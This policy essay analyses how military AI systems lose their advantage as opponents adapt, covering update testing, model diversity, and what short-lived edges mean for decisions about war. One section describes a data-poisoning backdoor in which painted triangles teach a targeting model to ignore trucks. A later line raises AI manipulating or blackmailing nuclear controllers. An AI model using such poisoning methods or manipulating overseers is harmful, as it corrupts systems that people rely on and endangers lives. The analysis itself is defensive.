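Every update could introduce new errors. Retraining can change any of a model's weights, so a model retrained to recognise trucks under nets may start mistaking farm buildings for trucks. Even a sensor software update can alter the images enough to lower a model's performance, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force.

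Showing that a dangerous error is rare takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A computer that processes ten stored pictures a second can run that many trials in five minutes, but the pictures have to be independent of each other, and 3,000 frames from one flight are not. At 20 live flights a day, the same test would take 150 days, while the opponent in the earlier example would have had a countermeasure after 60 days.

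Owners therefore have to test most updates on recordings and accept some risk. Suppose a fuller set of tests adds 20 days to F, reducing the share of time the system is effective from 67 to 55 per cent. If skipping those tests makes one update in ten useless until the next one, the system is still effective 60 per cent of the time on average, so the owner does better to skip them. The tests become worthwhile once about 18 per cent of updates would fail without them.

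That calculation includes only lost effectiveness. An update that makes an air-defence battery fire at friendly aircraft could do far more harm than a few weeks of poor results, and the owner might then switch the whole system off, as the US military effectively did with Patriot in 2003. Rushing an update makes more sense for a drone that searches for tanks where there are no civilians than for a battery near an airport.

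Bureaucracy can take longer than testing. Ruzic proposes that ethical review boards for combat trials of new systems decide within 72 hours instead of six months. If every software update needed a six-month review, the system in the earlier example would be effective only 22 per cent of the time.

Ruzic doubts that other countries could copy Ukraine's whole approach in peacetime, because it depends on people accepting risks that they would accept only if their country's existence were threatened. Other countries could adopt parts of it, such as placing engineers with military units.

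### Delivering updates

RAND's estimate of hours for loading software holds only if someone can reach the machine. A submarine on patrol, a drone in a sealed crate or a unit that keeps its radios off to avoid detection may wait weeks for an update. If a fifth of a fleet gets each fix 30 days late, those machines have only 30 days left before the next countermeasure arrives. They are effective a third of the time instead of two-thirds, and the fleet average falls from 67 to 60 per cent. Confusion may be the bigger problem, because crews need to know which version they have and which of the opponent's tricks still work against it.

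Loading software by hand also takes time. At five minutes per drone, updating a stock of 10,000 would take about 830 hours of work. But an army that uses up its attack drones within weeks can install the new version at the factory and use up the old drones without updating them.

Many owners depend on another country or company for updates, as Ukraine does with Patriot. Brave1 Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026). A dispute over prices, export rules or politics could therefore slow Ukraine's response to Russia. British companies that use Avengers Labs similarly depend on Ukraine for fresh data.

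### Training data that the opponent has shaped

When an owner retrains a model on combat data, the model learns from images of things the opponent has arranged. The National Academies warn that an opponent can use camouflage and deception to corrupt the retraining data. They are particularly concerned about backdoors, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden signal that the opponent can use later.

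Suppose an army paints a white triangle on its wrecked trucks. The people labelling the system owner's training images correctly mark the wrecks as not worth attacking, and the model learns that a triangle means a wreck. The army then paints triangles on its working trucks. Every label was right, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The National Academies say nobody can test for every possible trigger, and recommend software that monitors a model for falling performance while it is in use.

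A physical attack like this would be hard to carry out. The army would need to get enough marked wrecks into the training data for the model to learn the connection, and to know roughly how the owner chooses and labels its pictures. Someone might also notice the triangles. There appears to be no public record of either side doing this in Ukraine.

Ordinary decoys can also shape the data unintentionally. If crews report hits on decoys as hits on real launchers, the next model will learn to attack decoys more confidently. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping a set of older, carefully checked pictures for testing, and by holding back doubtful new ones until someone has confirmed what they show. Both precautions slow the response to a real change.

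### Identical systems with the same flaw

Drones that run the same model share its weaknesses. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a flaw in one autonomous weapon could make large numbers of the same type fail at once. The cause might be a software error, a hacker, or an enemy who manipulates the weapons' behaviour. Scharre is mainly concerned with weapons that attack their own side, but the same problem arises when an enemy tries to hide. A disguise that hides a truck from one drone would also hide it from every other drone with the same model.

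Scharre treats the time between a failure and its correction, here D + F, as a key element of risk. A weapon that waits for a person's approval after each task gives that person a chance to catch a mistake before it does more damage. With a fully autonomous weapon, the owner may not find out about a mistake until the mission is over. Keeping a person involved therefore shortens D for wrong attacks, but it helps much less with a truck that the software never points out.

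An owner could give different drones different models, so that one trick would not defeat them all. How much this helps depends on whether a trick designed for one model works on the others. In the RAND experiment, accuracy was 73 per cent without an attack, 8 per cent against an attacker with the weights and 16 per cent against one with only the training data. These figures allow a rough estimate for a fleet split equally among four designs trained on the same data, if an opponent steals one design and uses it to develop an attack on all four. With accuracy of 8 per cent for the stolen design and 16 per cent for the others, the fleet would average (8 + 3 × 16)/4 = 14 per cent. If the attack did not work on the other three, the average would be 57 per cent.

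On those figures, diversity adds only six percentage points. That may understate the benefit, since the two designs in the experiment were the same type of network, one with 64 layers and the other with 32. Shelved models trained on separate parts of the data did worse because each had less to learn from. Ukraine has over 1,000 interception models from more than 130 companies, but models trained on the same shared pictures may end up with the same blind spots.

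Using different kinds of sensor is more promising. Zhang and colleagues note that a pattern printed to fool a camera would not fool a radar. But they also give an example of sensors failing together, the self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps track of an object even when it is unsure what the object is.

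Model diversity may be more useful for noticing a countermeasure than for resisting one. Suppose an owner assigns four models to drones at random, and in November one model's hit rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent while the others stay at 60. Snow would probably have affected all four, so the owner can reasonably suspect that the opponent has found a weakness in that model. The owner can also switch those drones to one of the other three models while engineers work on a fix, but has to test and maintain four models instead of one.

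### What newer AI changes for both sides

In spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found critical software security flaws that people had missed for years. Grossman and Goldman report that smaller, specialised models could find some of the same flaws. An opponent may therefore not need the most advanced AI to find a flaw, although a flaw may be easier to find after someone else has shown that it exists.

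These were flaws in computer code, which is only part of a military AI system. An opponent with a captured drone might use such a model to find a way past its encryption or a mistake in the program that steers it. Finding a disguise that fools the image recogniser is a different task, although AI can help by writing software to test thousands of disguises. These searches can also be fast if the opponent has enough computers. Training the program that beat KataGo took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, and 1,000 processors could in principle do the same work in just over two days.

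The owner can use the same tools to search for weaknesses before the opponent finds them. AI can also check far more drone video than people have time to watch, which should shorten D. It can help engineers write and test a fix, which should shorten F. RAND's 2022 estimate of days to weeks for development may already be too long for a simple software problem.

If AI makes both sides twice as fast at everything (L = 30, D = 10 and F = 5), the system is still effective 67 per cent of the time, though it goes through twice as many versions a year. But AI will not speed up every step equally. If it halves L and D while retesting and training keep F at 10 days, the share falls to 60 per cent. If the owner also still takes 20 days to notice, it falls to 50 per cent. The opponent has slow steps too, since someone has to make the new disguise and get it to hundreds of drivers.

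No army has published how long it took to notice that an opponent had beaten a particular AI model, or to replace that model. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* gives only the Ukrainian military's view of the general pace of change. Ukraine could probably calculate both times from DELTA's records if they show which software each drone carried. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, because Russia could use them to estimate how long a new way of beating a model would keep working.

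## How a short-lived advantage affects decisions about war

Leaders who expect a military AI system to lose its advantage may be tempted to start a war while it still works. Others may start one because of impressive past results that the opponent has since learned to prevent. Neither risk would arise if the advantage were permanent, as some people expect it to be for the first state with very advanced AI.

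### Striking before the edge fades

Political scientists say that a state has a window of opportunity when it is stronger now than it expects to be later. A window can lead to war only if the advantage is large enough to change who would probably win and will soon shrink whether or not the state uses it. The rival must also be unable to offer a deal that it would still keep after recovering, a problem that the political scientist James Fearon analysed in 1995.

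Suppose two states dispute a territory, and one of them has a new AI system. The system's owner would win a war over the territory 65 per cent of the time now, but only 40 per cent once its opponent has adapted. Each side's losses in a war would equal 10 per cent of the territory's value. Fighting now is therefore worth 55 per cent of the territory to the owner (65 − 10). Once the opponent has adapted, fighting would be worth 50 per cent to the opponent (60 − 10), so it would never concede more than the other 50. The owner does better by fighting now, because its chance of winning is about to fall by 25 points, which is more than the two sides' combined losses of 20 points.

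That threshold is lower when war has lower costs for the owner. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* warns that autonomous weapons may make wars easier to start by keeping the attacker's soldiers out of danger. If the owner's costs dropped from 10 per cent to 3, the threshold would be a 14-point fall in its chance of winning.

The opponent could still prevent the war by handing over 60 per cent of the territory at once, as long as it could not take the land back later. Both sides would then do better than if they fought. A promise of yearly payments would not work, because the opponent could stop paying once it had adapted.

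The argument is weakest in assuming that the advantage will shrink even if the system is not used. The advantage erodes through use, so an unused system may be just as effective next year. In that case its owner has no deadline for attacking, but does have a reason to make the first attack large, because the opponent starts learning as soon as the attack begins. The owner does face a deadline if the system is already in daily use, or if it has low persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, meaning that it may lose its effectiveness even if unused, for example because a spy steals it.

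A very short-lived advantage may also be worth too little to justify a war. Suppose the system would add 25 percentage points to the owner's chance of winning if it worked throughout a 12-month war. If it works for only two months, and its effect is proportional to time, it adds about four points. But the effect is not proportional to time if the first few weeks decide the war, and an owner who expects such a war has good reason to use everything at once.

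Clear cases of a state starting a war to exploit a single weapon are hard to find. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, but they did not attack the Soviet Union. Japan was losing ground in much more than one technology when it attacked the United States in 1941. An embargo was draining its oil reserves, and American shipyards were building a far larger navy.

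In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also conclude that war over advanced AI is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state defending a monopoly resembles the owner of a military AI system that is losing its advantage, except that the state fears rivals will build their own AI rather than learn to counter its AI.

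The weaker side, by contrast, may be more willing to wait if it expects its rival's edge to fade. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either attack its rival's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but attacking may look like the smaller loss if a sudden jump would give the rival a decisive advantage. They argue that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond.

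### Relying on old performance figures

Leaders can also misjudge a war if they rely on uncorrected figures for how well a system worked before the opponent adapted. Suppose a plan calls for 1,000 hits a month for three months, using drones that have hit their targets 75 per cent of the time. Planners order 4,000 drones. If the opponent cuts the hit rate to 25 per cent after the first month, the plan needs about 9,300 drones. With only 4,000, the army gets about 1,700 hits instead of 3,000.

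Ruzic writes that American procurement gives more weight to accuracy and reliability than to the cost of each successful attack or the time it takes to field a change. Officials may therefore know how accurate a drone was in tests, but not how quickly its maker could restore that accuracy if it fell.

Outdated estimates can also prevent a peaceful deal. In the territorial dispute, suppose the opponent has secretly found a countermeasure. The owner still thinks it would win 65 per cent of the time, so it will not accept less than 55 per cent of the territory. The opponent knows the owner's true chance is 40 per cent, so it will not give up more than 50 per cent of the territory. The opponent could prove this by revealing the countermeasure, but the owner might then fix the system.

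A careful staff can avoid much of this by checking the date of each figure and planning for a range of results. Old figures can also understate how well a system works. For example, an enemy that relied on the summer's figures after Ukraine's recent improvement against jet-powered drones would have expected too many of its drones to get through. Leaders consider much more than one system before going to war, and an outdated figure is most dangerous when the whole plan depends on a quick victory with that system.

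### The CSIS crisis games

No experiment appears to have tested how leaders react to outdated performance figures. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested a related problem, not knowing how a rival uses AI. The think tank ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power.

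CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups with almost identical briefings. One group learned how extensive Purple's AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The players did not know that Purple's moves were scripted to escalate in every round.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military measures. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

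Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to which mix of measures the players chose, how forceful those measures were, which part of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The exception was the third round, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks. They hoped that hitting harder would make up for what they did not know and stop the war from getting worse.

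That result could easily be due to chance. CSIS reports six comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, six independent comparisons produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. The first round shows a hint of the same pattern, with 60 per cent of the less informed group's choices at the third of six levels of force, compared with 36 per cent of the other group's. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States.

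The less informed players knew that they lacked information, whereas a leader with outdated figures is wrongly confident. Such a leader might behave like the better informed players at first, then escalate after discovering during the war that the figures are no longer accurate. The games did not test this, though some players raised the related danger that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its AI of new information and leave its leaders with outdated advice.

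The political scientist Sarah Kreps also argues, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025, with Brundage and colleagues), that uncertainty about a rival's AI is more dangerous than the AI's power. But more information does not always prevent war, and Pruet and colleagues note that it can encourage a reckless attack by making leaders confident of winning.

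### The claim that an AI lead could last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if AI progress becomes fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a nuclear-armed rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this and describes the related view that the leader could then keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

This view holds only if one state reaches very advanced AI first, turns it into usable military power before the others catch up, can defeat them with that power, and then stops them from recovering. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. It also points out that if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain a decisive advantage.

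Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear-armed rivals would adapt. Even without equally good AI, they could disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, put out decoys, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country. Rivals can also start adapting before they have seen a system used. American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

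Fearon also stresses that a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces would need thousands of things to go right, without a realistic test beforehand. If the strike had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 per cent. Spare missiles and sensors would improve the odds, but the attacker could not test whether the improvement was enough.

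Rivals may act before the weapons exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts sabotage, and possibly missile strikes on data centres. It argues that better AI would probably not bring military dominance quickly, because armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics had been comparatively slow.

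### RAND's report on numbers and deception

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) give further reasons to doubt that having the best AI would be enough to win. Their RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), examines how AI affects the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace.

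ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example of 300 autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones, in which each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The report uses Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win.

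The law assumes that quality stays constant during the fight. If the drones' owner learned enough about the fighters to halve their advantage in lethality, it would need 637 drones to win instead of 901. Familiarity would therefore help the larger force, but it would reduce the number of drones needed by less than half.

The ratio of nine to one comes from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 in the Second World War. The RAND researchers suggest this is probably about as large as such an advantage can get against a capable rival. Anyone who expects superintelligence to design weapons far beyond human ability would reject that limit, and could also reply that the state with the best AI might build the most drones.

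The report agrees with Geist and Blumenthal that AI should help the side that hides. Software could coordinate decoys and schedule troop movements for times when no satellite is overhead. Combining data from many sensors is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, but a commander may need only a good approximate answer. Missing information is a more serious obstacle, since even a superintelligent system cannot analyse data it does not have.

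### Winning before the opponent learns

The historical record may make adaptation look more reliable than it is, because a country has to survive long enough to adapt. Germany could recover from Window because the war continued, while France fell within six weeks of the German attack in 1940. If a very capable AI could win a war in days, the opponent's ability to learn over months would not matter. This argument is much stronger for countries without nuclear weapons than for those that could still retaliate with them after losing most of their army.

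AI could also advance science faster than armed forces can respond. Pruet and colleagues consider the possibility, without forecasting it, that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first patrol.

A system might also plan so far ahead that studying it doesn't help its opponents. Suppose retreating down a road looks safe for the next eight decisions but leads to encirclement at the twelfth. Opponents who can reliably plan only eight decisions ahead will take the road, even if they have studied the system for months. Pruet and colleagues argue that a small improvement in planning could therefore make a sudden difference, once one side can set traps that the other cannot foresee.

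A lead could also last if the owner keeps changing its systems faster than anyone can counter them. In the earlier formula, if countermeasures take 60 days and the owner needs only one day to notice and fix each failure, its system is effective 98 per cent of the time. SCSP, a Washington think tank, expects the side that learns and adapts fastest to win (*Offset X Evolved*, 2025). Clark, Patt and Crone of the Hudson Institute think the first military to build the infrastructure for fast adaptation could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage". They compare that military with Prussia, which built the organisations to use railways in war before its rivals did. But France reorganised its army and railways after its defeat in 1871, so Prussia's example is better evidence for a lead that lasts a few wars than for a permanent one.

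Disconnecting computers would not protect against AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, and Fearon admits to having no good answer to this.

Leaders may act on a belief in lasting dominance even if it is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that this belief could drive a dangerous race. They recommend making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. A country could do both without knowing whether an AI lead would last. A rival would also have less to gain from attacking data centres that could recover quickly.
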